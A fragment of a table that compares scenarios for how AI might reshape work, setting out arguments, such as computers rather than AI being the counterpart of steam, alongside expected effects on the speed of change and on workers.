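| Software needs no new buildings, and AI can help redesign work | Little effect | Faster than electrification, but slower than progress in AI itself | Worse, with less time to adjust |
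| Computers, not AI, are the counterpart of steam | Little effect | More sudden, because the slow early decades are over | Better at first, then worse |
| Machines still can't do many manual tasks | Smaller until robots improve | Less sudden | Better for manual workers, for now |
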